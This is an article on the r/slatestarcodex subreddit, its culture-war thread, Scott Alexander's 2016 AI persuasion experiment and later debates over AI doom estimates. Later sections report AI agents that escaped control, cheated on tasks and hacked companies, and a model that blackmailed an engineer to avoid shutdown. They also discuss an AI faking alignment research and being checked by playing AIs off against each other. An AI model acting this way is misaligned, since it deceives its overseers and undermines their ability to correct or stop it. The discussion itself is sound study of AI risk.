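# r/slatestarcodex and the AI risk debate among Astral Codex Ten readers

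## The subreddit and the removal of its culture-war thread

r/slatestarcodex is a forum on Reddit for readers of Scott Alexander, the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex (SSC) from 2013 to 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), since 2021. Both cover psychiatry, medicine, philosophy, politics and, fairly often, the dangers of artificial intelligence. They became a gathering place for the rationalist community, a loose network around the website LessWrong whose members try to reason better and were worrying about AI well before OpenAI existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has praised the blog.

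A reader started the subreddit, and its volunteer moderators later made Alexander an honorary moderator, as he recounts in his February 2019 Slate Star Codex post *RIP Culture War Thread*. He occasionally removed spam and otherwise left the moderating to them. So the views expressed in his posts, in the comments under them, on the subreddit and in his reader surveys are separate, and they often conflict.

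r/slatestarcodex had 66,740 subscribers in late 2024, when *intellectual discourse as emotional validation* was the newest post on its front page. That number overstates the active membership, since a subscriber may not have visited in years. Reddit has since stopped displaying subscriber counts as its measure of size, as it announced in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* (2025). For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, a reader's essay on the blog's comment section, counts 24,485 people who have contributed to the two blogs, mostly by commenting. Under the subreddit's rules, members should put effort into their posts and bring evidence in proportion to how partisan and inflammatory a claim is. The rules also forbid culture-war topics.

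The argument about AI in both places goes roughly like this. Companies may build AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and AGI may lead to superintelligence, which would far exceed any human at nearly all of it. People call this transition the takeoff, and a fast one takes about a year or less. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example is a machine that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. This is why people worry about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Members argue about timelines (when AGI or superintelligence will arrive) and about p(doom),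 the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

### One thread for politics

In the subreddit's early years, the subjects that stirred people most, such as Trump, race and gender, began to crowd out the rest. The moderators confined them to a single weekly "culture-war thread" so that people who didn't want to read about them could avoid them. The term "culture war" has no sharp definition. The Motte, the community that later inherited the thread, uses it in *Culture War Roundup for the week of April 24, 2023* (2023) for controversial issues "that fall along set tribal lines".

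According to Alexander, the rest of the forum went back to cognitive science, medicine and other less polarizing topics, as the moderators had wanted. They had not expected the thread to become so popular. It drew thousands of comments a week, some from Reddit users who had never heard of the blog, and became a community with its own members and norms. This was probably because anyone who wanted that kind of argument now knew where to find it every week, under six volunteers who removed slurs and spam but allowed nearly any opinion.

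Participants valued the thread, often with large reservations. Alexander quoted nine of them in his post. One thought practically every criticism of the thread was true but still called it the most civil forum of its kind. Another, who leaned towards social justice, credited it with improving the thinking of several dozen friends who had never posted there. Alexander acknowledged that he rarely read the thread, which matters for the claims he went on to make about its politics.

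### The closure

Alexander did not own the subreddit, but it carried his blog's name, and people who objected to the thread targeted him. By Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex, they said that neo-Nazis dominated the thread, then the subreddit, then the blog's readership, and finally that he was a neo-Nazi himself. He is Jewish and lost distant relatives in the Holocaust. Strangers messaged his friends to tell them to drop him. Somebody offered money for discrediting information, others posted his real name on Twitter, and one person posed as a patient and phoned the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. He kept his job and his friends, but he had what he called a nervous breakdown and, for a couple of weeks, avoided all human contact outside work.

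Nearly all of this rests on Alexander's word. He left out specifics and links so as not to encourage the people responsible, and conceded that this made the story harder to prove. He also blamed part of the hostility on his own opinions and bad judgment. An account by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supports the timing. In *De-sneering my life*, he wrote on 27 February 2019 that four months earlier he had been one of the friends urging Alexander to separate the thread from his brand. That fits the date Alexander gave for first approaching the moderators, around October 2018.

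The moderators disagreed about whether to move the thread to a forum with no tie to the blog. The first few Scott Alexander spoke to liked the idea, and one of them, a college teacher, feared for his own job while the tie remained. Those closest to the thread strongly opposed the move. They argued that most of the comments were inoffensive, that the conversations could not happen elsewhere, and that giving way would reward the harassers. Nine people, the top moderators and some other stakeholders, voted 5 to 4 to close the thread. The details took another three months to settle, and the thread closed for good in February 2019.

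The vote hardly interrupted the arguing and did not reduce it. Moderators who had wanted to keep the culture-war thread, led by ZorbaTHut, cjet79 and baj2235, opened a new subreddit, r/TheMotte. After a week its top post had 4,243 comments; the old thread had also drawn thousands a week.

One of Alexander's motives directly concerned AI. Around the time of the breakdown, he had gained more reason to think the blog "could contribute to really important things", and he named AI, effective charity and meta-science (the study of how science is done). He expected contributing to be harder during a harassment campaign, and some of his attackers had threatened to use his reputation against the causes he cared about.

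This was one reason among several, and he writes much less about it than about his health, but it was sensible. In 2019 most people saw AI risk as a fringe worry and tended to judge it by who was voicing it. Viliam, a commenter under the post, complained that people found fear of superhuman AI silly when it came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, but took it seriously once Elon Musk said something similar. Another commenter, LadyJane, thought it reasonable to give more weight to someone with a record of success in technology. Either way, a blogger whom strangers knew mainly as the host of a racist thread would have made a poor advocate.

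### Did the thread lean right?

Alexander denied that it did. He had asked in his latest reader survey who took part in the thread, and 51% of participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right. The figures apparently come from Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019), which had 8,171 respondents. Participants who identified as Democrats outnumbered those who identified as Republicans by slightly less than two to one, and only about 14% felt even somewhat favourable towards Trump. But 7% identified as alt-right, 13% were against homosexuality, 9% opposed using transgender people's preferred pronouns, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi.

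Few members of the right-leaning half called themselves plain conservatives. Most were libertarians or neoreactionaries (adherents of a technocratic movement hostile to democracy). So the mix of left and right differed from the ordinary American one, whatever the totals.

The bigger problem is that the survey counted people, while visitors to the thread read comments. If right-of-centre participants wrote twice as much as the others on average, then 49% of the people would have produced about 66% of the comments, and the thread would have leaned clearly right even though the survey showed an even split. Alexander's own history of the thread also implies a gap in the survey. He ran it on the blog, so participants who had come from elsewhere on Reddit without ever hearing of the blog were the least likely to fill it in, and nobody knows their politics.

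Alexander's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), published on Slate Star Codex, gives some reason to think that the right did write more. It compares readers' politics with how often they commented on the blog. The political scale runs from 1 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), so the midpoint is 5.5.

| How often the reader commented on the blog | Average political position |
|---|---|
| Never | 4.5 |
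| Less than once a month | 4.7 |
| At least once a month | 5.1 |
| At least once a week | 5.2 |
| Many times a week | 6.3 |

The average rises at every step, and only the heaviest commenters are right of centre. Alexander played this down because there were only 45 of them, against 54 in the weekly group, and concluded that liberal comments probably still had an extremely slight majority. That inference is shaky, because a few dozen people can easily shift the average comment even though they are too few to shift the average reader. If "many times a week" means ten, those 45 people wrote 450 comments a week and the 54 weekly commenters wrote about 54.

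The 6.3 can't be applied directly to the subreddit because it is an average over 45 people, describes the blog's comment section, and predates the closure by two years. Still, the general pattern is familiar. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) found that frequent commenters on Facebook were more likely than other users to be interested in politics. Using a survey of a forum's members to describe its contents assumes that people who post often resemble those who rarely post.

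When challenged, Alexander once picked ten comments at random from the thread and judged four neutral, three liberal and three conservative. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the conservative share runs from about 7% to 65%. Of the six political comments, three were conservative, and the interval for that share is wider, from 12% to 88%. The 66% in the two-to-one scenario above is well within that range. In reply to a charge of blatant bias against transgender people, he also counted mentions of them over three weeks of threads and found five, none hostile. That is oddly few for threads of several thousand comments each, which suggests that the count missed many.

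Alexander's critics had a better argument than he acknowledged, and some of them made it in the comments under Aaronson's post. In the post, Aaronson said he had stopped reading r/SneerClub a little over a month earlier. That subreddit, which has about 2,000 members, mocks rationalists and their friends, and is evidently the forum that Alexander described, without naming it, as existing to insult him. Several of the commenters were former readers of the culture-war thread who had ended up on r/SneerClub.

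One of them, whom Aaronson addressed as "Sad anon", had argued against white nationalists in the thread for more than two years before giving up. By this account, the racists outnumbered their opponents and had endless time, and as other liberals drifted away, those who stayed were even more outnumbered. Another former participant told much the same story and added that calling someone a white nationalist could get you banned. Both said that votes favoured the other side. Upvotes help decide which comments people see on Reddit, and neither a survey of members nor a random sample of comments can show this voting pattern.

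One critic argued that a small random sample of comments would look fine because most comments in any thread are about nothing much, and that the test was what people wrote about race or Trump. The critic linked to some highly upvoted comments, including a defence of white nationalism, but acknowledged that the links were cherry-picked. The same critic cited an analysis of the blog's 2018 survey in which right-wing readers outnumbered left-wing ones among frequent commenters.

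Aaronson had spent some hours reading the threads. He found appalling comments, but as often as not someone had calmly argued against them or gently mocked them. He wondered whether the disillusioned readers had been doing what he did with r/SneerClub, looking for material that would upset them and scrolling past the rest. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the voting, and he admitted that he could not reconcile the survey with so many firsthand reports. He also thought the answer made no practical difference, because a good thread would stay good under another name and Alexander was better off without it if it was a "viper pit".

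The later history of The Motte provides only weak evidence. After it left Reddit, critics on r/slatestarcodex wrote a post-mortem declaring it dead, and members of The Motte replied at length. Many dismissed the critics as people who had never encountered real disagreement, while others conceded much of the criticism. One member reviewed the top posts in the weekly thread at the time and found "almost only unchallenged right wing posts". The response was that the posts were anti-woke but not right-wing. Another member, whose own views on race had helped drive people away, wrote a guarded defence of those who left. On a separate occasion, a moderator of The Motte wrote that the place "has trended rightward over time", but judged from experience that warnings and bans fell about evenly on left and right.

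None of that shows how the thread looked in 2018, since both the membership and the host had changed. It does fit the process that "Sad anon" described, in which members of a minority tire and leave, and those who remain tire faster. The participants were probably close to evenly split, as Alexander said, and the comments probably leaned right, as his critics said, by an amount that nobody measured. The threads were public, so someone could have taken a few hundred random comments on race, gender and Trump, weighted them by votes, and had them rated by people who did not know the purpose. That would have been much better evidence than ten comments or a page of links.

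### What followed

The use of Alexander's real name became an issue again sixteen months later, in June 2020, when a technology reporter at The New York Times was preparing an article about the blog. By Alexander's account, the reporter told him that the paper's policy was to use real names. On 23 June, Alexander deleted every post on the blog. More than six thousand people signed a petition in his support within days. The posts came back in July with commenting switched off, so readers could no longer hold discussions there.

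Some of those who had lost the comment section founded Data Secrets Lox, a separate forum whose name is an anagram of Slate Star Codex. A member recalled, in The Motte's *Thought this would be useful*, that not everyone wanted to move to Reddit or even had an account there. Alexander quit his job, arranged his life so that he could live with the exposure, and launched Astral Codex Ten on 21 January 2021, where he published his full name himself. The Times ran its article three weeks later. The Motte produced offshoots of its own and then left Reddit; by April 2023 its weekly thread was running on its own website. The Motte's *Rules* repeats the old forum's rule about evidence almost word for word.

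There is no evidence that the ban on political topics changed how the subreddit discusses AI, and nobody seems to have looked. A comparison of the months before and after would be hard to interpret. The moderators had already confined politics to the culture-war thread about three years earlier, so closing that thread in 2019 changed little for the AI threads. OpenAI also announced GPT-2, the language model that first made many readers take machine-written text seriously, in the month the thread closed, so improving models could explain any change since.

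It is unclear how firmly the moderators enforce the ban. One member of The Motte complained that enforcement had vanished completely, but that member had a grudge against the subreddit's newer, more left-wing arrivals. The front page of r/slatestarcodex in late 2024 lends the complaint a little support, since the newest post was a long essay about how people argue over the war between Israel and Hamas. Only one of the fourteen newest posts dealt with AI. The poster compared Bostrom's paperclip machine with one that filled the universe with brains in vats, each built to feel as much well-being as possible for the least energy, and asked whether anyone should prefer the second.

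## What AI risk essays did to readers' opinions, 2015 to 2016

In September 2016 Scott Alexander set out to test, on his own readers, whether essays about AI risk change people's minds. Most of them already knew the debate well, partly from his writing. They had been arguing since the previous December about Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which he wrote just after Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would give its work away.

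### The case against open AI

Altman had told an interviewer that the best protection against one all-powerful AI was for everyone to have AI. He reasoned that most people are decent, so their many AIs would restrain those of the occasional villain. Alexander agreed that this would work in a world where AI improves slowly and does what its owners want, because there would be many systems of similar strength. The main danger would then be one company or person ending up with the only good AI, and publishing everything would prevent that.

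He doubted that the real world is like this, mainly because of how evolution went. He estimated that it took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to early humans with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies well below human level. Once programmers can build something as clever as a cow, they may reach and then pass human intelligence largely by simulating more neurons. In that case, who owns a copy would hardly matter, because there would be little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls.

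He worried about control as well as speed. Excellent engineers had worked on Google Maps for years, and it still occasionally directed someone over a cliff. Google can patch such errors, but a system more capable than its makers might understand that they had meant something else and still resist the patch. He thought people would also resist if aliens claimed to have designed us and wanted to add an urge to eat our children that they had left out by mistake.

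Openness makes this worse because AI developers are racing each other. Alexander imagined a Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral saves time by skipping the tests, and so wins if neither has a head start. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he has no lead, because Dr. Amoral can download his work and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

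Alexander weighed this against the harms that openness might prevent, such as a software monopoly or better AI for the rich, and found none of them comparable to extinction. He dealt with these harms rather quickly, relying on governments to break up any company that grew too strong. He was also puzzled that Musk, who had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, would back openness. His best explanation was the same AI race that made him oppose it. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and his gloomiest guess was that OpenAI was an act of desperation by careful people who could not keep up any other way.

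### Readers' objections

The post drew 798 comments. A commenter called Daniel proposed testing for the danger, arguing that if rat-level AI had many serious bugs, an open lab would let everyone know in time. Alexander replied that the worst bugs can't be found in weaker systems. His example was the sex drive, which evolved because it led animals to reproduce. It worked in every species until humans became intelligent enough to invent contraception.

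Gbdub, another commenter, saw a tension between Alexander's claims that humans differ in kind from rats and that adding neurons to a cow-level AI could produce more than a very clever cow. This is probably the best objection in the discussion. Both claims can be true, because growth alone sometimes brings new abilities, but the essay supports this idea with little more than the analogy to evolution.

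Others thought Alexander had picked the wrong target. Murphy pointed out that AI researchers already published nearly everything, and that a classmate had used published papers to build a translation program almost as good as Google's. Alexander accepted the point but said he worried more when the people most concerned about safety adopted openness as their safety policy. Quiot, an academic AI researcher who knew many of those involved, expected OpenAI to be an ordinary research lab whatever its founders said about the future. vV_Vv asked why Alexander objected to open research rather than to the secret labs of profit-seeking companies, which fit the description of Dr. Amoral much better.

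When Anonymaus said that many researchers put superhuman AI at least 40 years away, Alexander agreed that this was likely but thought OpenAI still changed the field. Asked what people should do instead, he recommended abstract safety research like that done at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because Dr. Good would lose less time if that work were ready in advance. He would have been fairly happy with OpenAI if it had kept its findings secret. He thought government regulation was probably a bad idea, though he could imagine changing his mind.

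The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, republished Alexander's blog essay. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted public opinion to turn against large secret AI projects, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He disputed the part about takeoff, citing the computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. In August, Krakovna (2016) looked back in *Clopen AI* on a year of discussion in which people working on AI safety disagreed about openness.

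Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paperclip example, favoured openness about safety measures and goals, but warned that openness about source code and science could make the AI race so close that the winner would have no time for safety. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quotes these conclusions. A later post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, cited both Bostrom and Alexander in arguing that OpenAI had made the race worse.

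OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever accepted much of the argument. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog (Willison, 2024), Sutskever granted that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He proposed sharing the science early on, partly to attract recruits, and becoming less open as AI got closer. A commenter, Chris, had suggested nearly the same policy under Alexander's post. The policy depends on noticing in time that a fast takeoff is coming.

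### The experiment

On 22 September 2016, Alexander asked for volunteers in the Slate Star Codex post *AI Persuasion Experiment*. He had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether someone had already written a better one and whether such essays work at all. He especially invited people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid. About three thousand people took part.

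The last digit of a participant's birth date decided which of five essays they read, which is about as good as drawing lots. Four were about AI risk:

- *The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence*, from the popular blog Wait But Why
- a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*
- Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*
- Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*

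The fifth essay, the physicist Sean Carroll's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, had nothing to do with AI risk and served as a placebo. Alexander hosted all five on his own site and removed the authors' names. This mostly worked, as 67% of readers had no idea who had written their essay, 23% had a vague guess, and about 10% were fairly sure. Among readers, 70% finished their essay and another 22% read at least half.

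About half the participants answered the questions both before and after reading. The rest answered only afterwards, because giving a number beforehand might make people feel bound by it or obliged to raise it. Alexander chose his main outcome in advance, which was overall concern about AI risk, rated from 1 to 10.

According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern rose by about 0.5 points on average. All five groups ended up between 5 and 6. The four AI risk essays did not differ significantly from one another, but readers of those essays were significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. Alexander also asked about the separate steps of the argument, on the same scale:

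| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humanity? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Every nonzero change was statistically significant. Readers doubted a one-year takeoff the most, and then human-level AI before 2100. They were much more willing to believe that superintelligence would follow within 30 years and that humanity would lose a war with it. Alexander found this encouraging because the case for worrying about AI doesn't strictly depend on either of the doubted steps. But his case against OpenAI depended heavily on a fast takeoff, and after a year of hearing about it, his readers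 rated that step near the middle of the scale.

The answers also differ from what people said in the comments. PGD, a participant, found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if all it wanted was paperclips. Cantor thought the orthogonality thesis, which allows for such a machine, was the main obstacle to persuading people. But respondents rated hostility more likely than either of the steps they doubted. The question's wording probably raised the hostility ratings, because any conflict with human interests counted as hostility and respondents had to assume that nobody was making a particular effort to prevent it.

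The ends of the scale were labeled only "very unlikely" and "very likely", so the ratings are not probabilities, and multiplying them would not give a chance of catastrophe. The commenter switchnode pointed out that a 1 could mean anything from zero to 14%.

### What was left after a month

On 20 October, *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (Alexander, 2016) invited the participants back to answer a few questions without reading anything first. Alexander reported that about two-thirds of the effect remained, and that all four AI risk groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. In the comments he gave rounded figures of a rise of about 0.5 points on the day and a later fall of about 0.2. That leaves 0.3, or 60% of the original rise. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 73%, which is consistent with "two-thirds" but shows that the fraction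 is less exact than it sounds.

A commenter, Danielfrank, counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and 2,347 to the second, a loss of 35%. He suspected that people who disliked the subject had skipped the second survey, and that their absence might explain the increase. Alexander answered that the increase took place within the first survey, in a single sitting, before anyone could drop out. That is true of the 0.5-point increase, but dropouts could still have biased the one-month figure. If everyone who left had gone back to their original opinion, the average remaining rise would be about 0.2 points, or two-fifths of the original, though there is no particular reason to make such a pessimistic assumption.

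The follow-up form also initially had no option for people with birth dates ending in 8, who made up half of the placebo group. A reader noticed and Alexander fixed it, so the omission probably affected only the earliest responses.

### How much of it was persuasion?

Participants knew that Alexander cared about AI risk, and most of them liked him. The commenter suntzuanime suggested that some had simply been polite, and wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Removing the authors' names did not solve this problem, since everybody knew Alexander was running the study. Another participant, sconn, admitted feeling obliged to raise at least some scores to avoid looking immune to argument.

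Alexander pointed to the half of the sample who had given no earlier answers, and whose results matched everyone else's. This is good evidence that the first round of questions did not distort the second. As suntzuanime replied, it doesn't rule out politeness, because readers can give a host generous answers without having given lower ones first.

The placebo group is a better check, and its results are sobering. A commenter called PedroS used Alexander's published data to work out how many people each essay had persuaded:

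| Essay | Persuaded | No change | Moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait But Why | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| Cantor | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Cohen | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Carroll (placebo) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

By PedroS's count, half of the people who read about whether the universe is a simulation became more worried about AI, though he did not explain which question he had used. The AI risk essays persuaded about 63% of their readers, so roughly four in five of the people they seemed to persuade might have become more worried after reading anything at all. Perhaps the questions themselves made people take the subject more seriously. A group that answered twice without reading an essay, which the commenter Thecommexokid asked for, would have helped to show whether they did.

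Even the remaining gap of 13 percentage points may partly reflect politeness, if people in the placebo group guessed what they were reading and felt no pressure to change their answers. Alexander doubted that many had guessed, because he kept getting comments from people who couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI risk. Some people in the placebo group said they had no idea, but one found it "really obvious" and repeated their earlier answers as best they could remember. The essays probably persuaded some people, but the effect was smaller than the headline 0.5.

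It is also unclear whether the essays' arguments were what changed readers' minds. Readers criticized Cantor's essay as dry and academic and the Wait But Why essay for its unlabelled graphs, yet the two did about equally well. Cantor said that his was only about a fifth as long as the others. The commenter Salem concluded that reading any essay on AI risk had an effect just by bringing the subject to mind, regardless of the content. That fits the data, but the four essays may instead have had similar effects because they made similar arguments.

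Cantor's group lost more of its gain over the month than the others, which Alexander attributed to noise. Sonata Green objected that after a month this group was closer to the placebo group than to the other three, so it was odd to treat the smaller difference as real and the larger one as chance. Alexander recommended the Wait But Why essay but admitted that he might be reading too much into noise.

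### People who don't read the blog

Only about 2% of the participants had never heard of the AI risk debate, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Alexander therefore looked separately at the 38%, about a thousand people, who knew only a little about it. Their concern rose by 0.8 points. Given the smaller sample, he thought this was not very different from the average rise of 0.5, and he concluded that newcomers were no easier to persuade.

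But that average includes the newcomers, who made up 38% of the sample. If their scores rose by 0.8 and the whole sample's by 0.5, the better-informed readers' scores rose by only about 0.3. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance in groups of this size. It is also unsurprising, since the people who knew least started out least concerned and had heard fewer of the arguments.

This suggests that the essays might persuade outsiders more, but even the newcomers had volunteered to read a long essay about AI risk and already read a blog whose author worried about it. Someone interested in neither the blog nor AI might stop after a paragraph. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, and it didn't measure whether readers who became more concerned acted on their concern.

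Alexander hoped to ask the same people again after a year, when they would have forgotten which essay they had read and would have less reason to be polite about it. Two of them told him they would remember which one it was. The blog's three posts on the experiment date from September and October 2016, and no later results have turned up, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted longer than a month.

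## How likely is catastrophe? The argument since 2022

The volunteers in Alexander's 2016 experiment rated their concern from 1 to 10. Since 2022 people have mostly argued in percentages, which vary widely. *Wizards and prophets of AI draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as certain that we are doomed, Alexander as putting the chance at 33%, and Scott Aaronson as implying less than 2%. The economist Tyler Cowen and the psychologist Steven Pinker give no number. Cowen thinks nobody can know, and Pinker dismisses the arguments altogether.

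### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in two LessWrong posts. On 1 April 2022 he announced, only half joking, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Humanity would almost certainly lose, he wrote, so people should improve its slim odds and take some pride in that. In June he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe. The main one is that alignment has to work the first time an AI is able to kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from that failure. Researchers can safely study weaker systems, but he expected much of what they learn not to work on stronger ones.

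Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's list but thought it conflated two claims. He argued that people may get only one try with a system that could kill them, but can still learn a lot beforehand from systems that couldn't. This is the best reply to Yudkowsky, and Alexander's relative optimism depends on it.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put the case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It was a bestseller, with admirers ranging from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three technologists whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complained that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. That is true of much of the argument, but nobody can produce direct evidence of extinction in advance, so the argument has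 to be checked by whether its earlier steps come true.

A year after their book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to that summer's events at OpenAI, where groups of AI agents broke loose, coordinated to cheat on their tasks, gained internet access and hacked other companies. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents. It is weaker evidence for near-certain doom, because the agents failed visibly while people could still shut them down. Christiano had this sort of warning in mind. Less reassuringly, the agents broke loose in May, and OpenAI began to admit it only at the end of July.

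### Alexander's estimates

Alexander gave his 33% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer*, a post from March 2023. He observed that AI had been improving gradually and argued that, if this continued, there would be many AIs cleverer than the current ones but still too weak to kill everyone. Researchers could use them for alignment work. Some of these AIs would also misbehave in obvious ways and scare people into taking more care.

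An AI that understands its situation could behave well until it is strong enough to win. People would get no warning and couldn't trust its alignment research. So a lot depends on whether AI that can solve alignment arrives before AI that can plot successfully.

Some of the blog's commenters that spring doubted that an AI could kill everyone. One objected to a popular scenario involving nanobots, arguing that they would have to use much the same chemistry as bacteria, which have already had a billion years to evolve whatever that chemistry allows. Humans beat tigers with fire and forged iron, the commenter argued, but nanobots couldn't use either. Others replied that extinction doesn't require nanobots, since engineered pandemics and crop diseases might be enough. The objection applies to only one method of killing everyone, so it does little to lower the overall probability.

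By June 2026 Alexander had come down to 20%. In *My AI Opinions* (2026) he defined a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gave these estimates:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity, if companies do only the safety work that ordinary business incentives encourage | 50% |
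| The same, given the safety work companies actually do | 20% |
| If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, something else permanently curtails its potential | 30% |

The last row covers partly misaligned AI, AI that serves an abhorrent regime, and a war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80%, it adds 24 points, for a total of 44%. Alexander uses 20% as his p(doom), so he evidently counts only extinction. If a permanent dictatorship also counts as doom, his estimate would be well above 20%.

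Alexander still made his 2023 argument, with more detail about how an AI might cheat. A misaligned AI could pretend to work on alignment and deliberately fail. But it would want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do the research properly and then show humans faked results. Alexander thought humans had a reasonable chance of catching this, partly by playing AIs off against one another. Humans could promise an AI that the future would include some copies of it if it handed over its real research, and warn that rival AIs would probably achieve their own goals if it didn't. He admitted that his optimism probably came from not understanding the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

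An estimate of 20% is not unusual. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

### Whether to pause

People who agree that AI might kill everyone still disagree about whether to pause its development. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimated a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He supported pause activism "nervously but committedly" and preferred a monitored slowdown to a full stop.

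A 40% chance of a pause would cut his p(doom) from 20% to 12% if a pause removed the danger entirely. He left it at 20%, because pauses are more likely in worlds that were safer anyway and because a pause mostly delays the danger. He conceded that he might also be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

Alexander estimated that during a 30-year pause in AI development, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself through bioweapons, 5% through nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline, or about 14% altogether. He thought a pause was probably still worthwhile, but his numbers make a long one hard to defend on survival alone. It would have to reduce the risk from AI from 20% to below 7% to break even, and he expected pauses to help alignment only "a little". At the same rate, the other risks would total about 2.5% over a five-year pause, so reducing the AI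 risk to 18% would be enough. This comparison is somewhat unfair to long pauses, since some of the other risks would exist without one, but it supports his view that a pause of about five years is a much easier decision.

Blog commenters have mostly worried about China. One expected it to sign an agreement and cheat a few years later, when the American lead might be gone. Another replied that China's incentive to agree is strongest while it is behind, which is an argument for negotiating soon. Alexander's post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* also annoyed people, and he acknowledged several complaints about it the next week in *Open Thread 427*.

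### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as transformative as AI. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and thought we should go ahead with AI. Alexander accused him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers seeing an enormous alien starship approaching. We would have no idea what it would do, and that would not reassure anyone. Alexander added that someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, rather than one close to zero.

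The 50% is the weak point, because it depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Someone completely uncertain about whether AI will kill everyone would say 50%, but if the options are that AI kills everyone, enslaves them, enriches them or changes little, the same person would say 25%. Cowen's defenders can also point out that the effects of trying to stop AI are uncertain.

Alexander was right that ignorance is no reason to be calm, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 33% either. Both sides need specific arguments about AI. Cowen criticized the arguments for catastrophe, which is different from saying that nobody can know. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he quoted Pinker's complaint that believers in AI catastrophe build long chains of abstract reasoning out of dubious assumptions, and said his own view was not far off.

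### An essay against doom and its critics

Subreddit members discussed the arguments themselves when Richard Meadows, who writes the blog Deep Dish, published an essay on why he was no longer an AI doomer. The essay probably dates from around the middle of 2025, since he treats a test from that May as recent. In the test, Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an engineer when threatened with shutdown.

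Meadows claimed that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not turn into agents with goals of their own. AGI will need a completely different kind of algorithm, and once it exists it will be a sort of person, open to persuasion. Hundreds of people responded, and in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* he sorted their criticisms into eight:

- Reinforcement learning has barely started.
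- Agents don't need survival instincts to be dangerous.
- His position on the orthogonality thesis is not reassuring.
- A killer that thinks at the speed of light would be worse than a human one.
- He naively assumes that morality is objective.
- Language models are already creative.
- He should ally himself with the doomers even if he is right.
- He is still a doomer, just with longer timelines.

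The most important objection concerned reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. mirrortruth, a member of r/slatestarcodex, said companies had so far applied it mostly to mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and would move on to everything else. Another member, thomas_mk, argued that evolution gave humans creativity and agency because they are generally useful, and that enough reinforcement learning would select for them in machines too.

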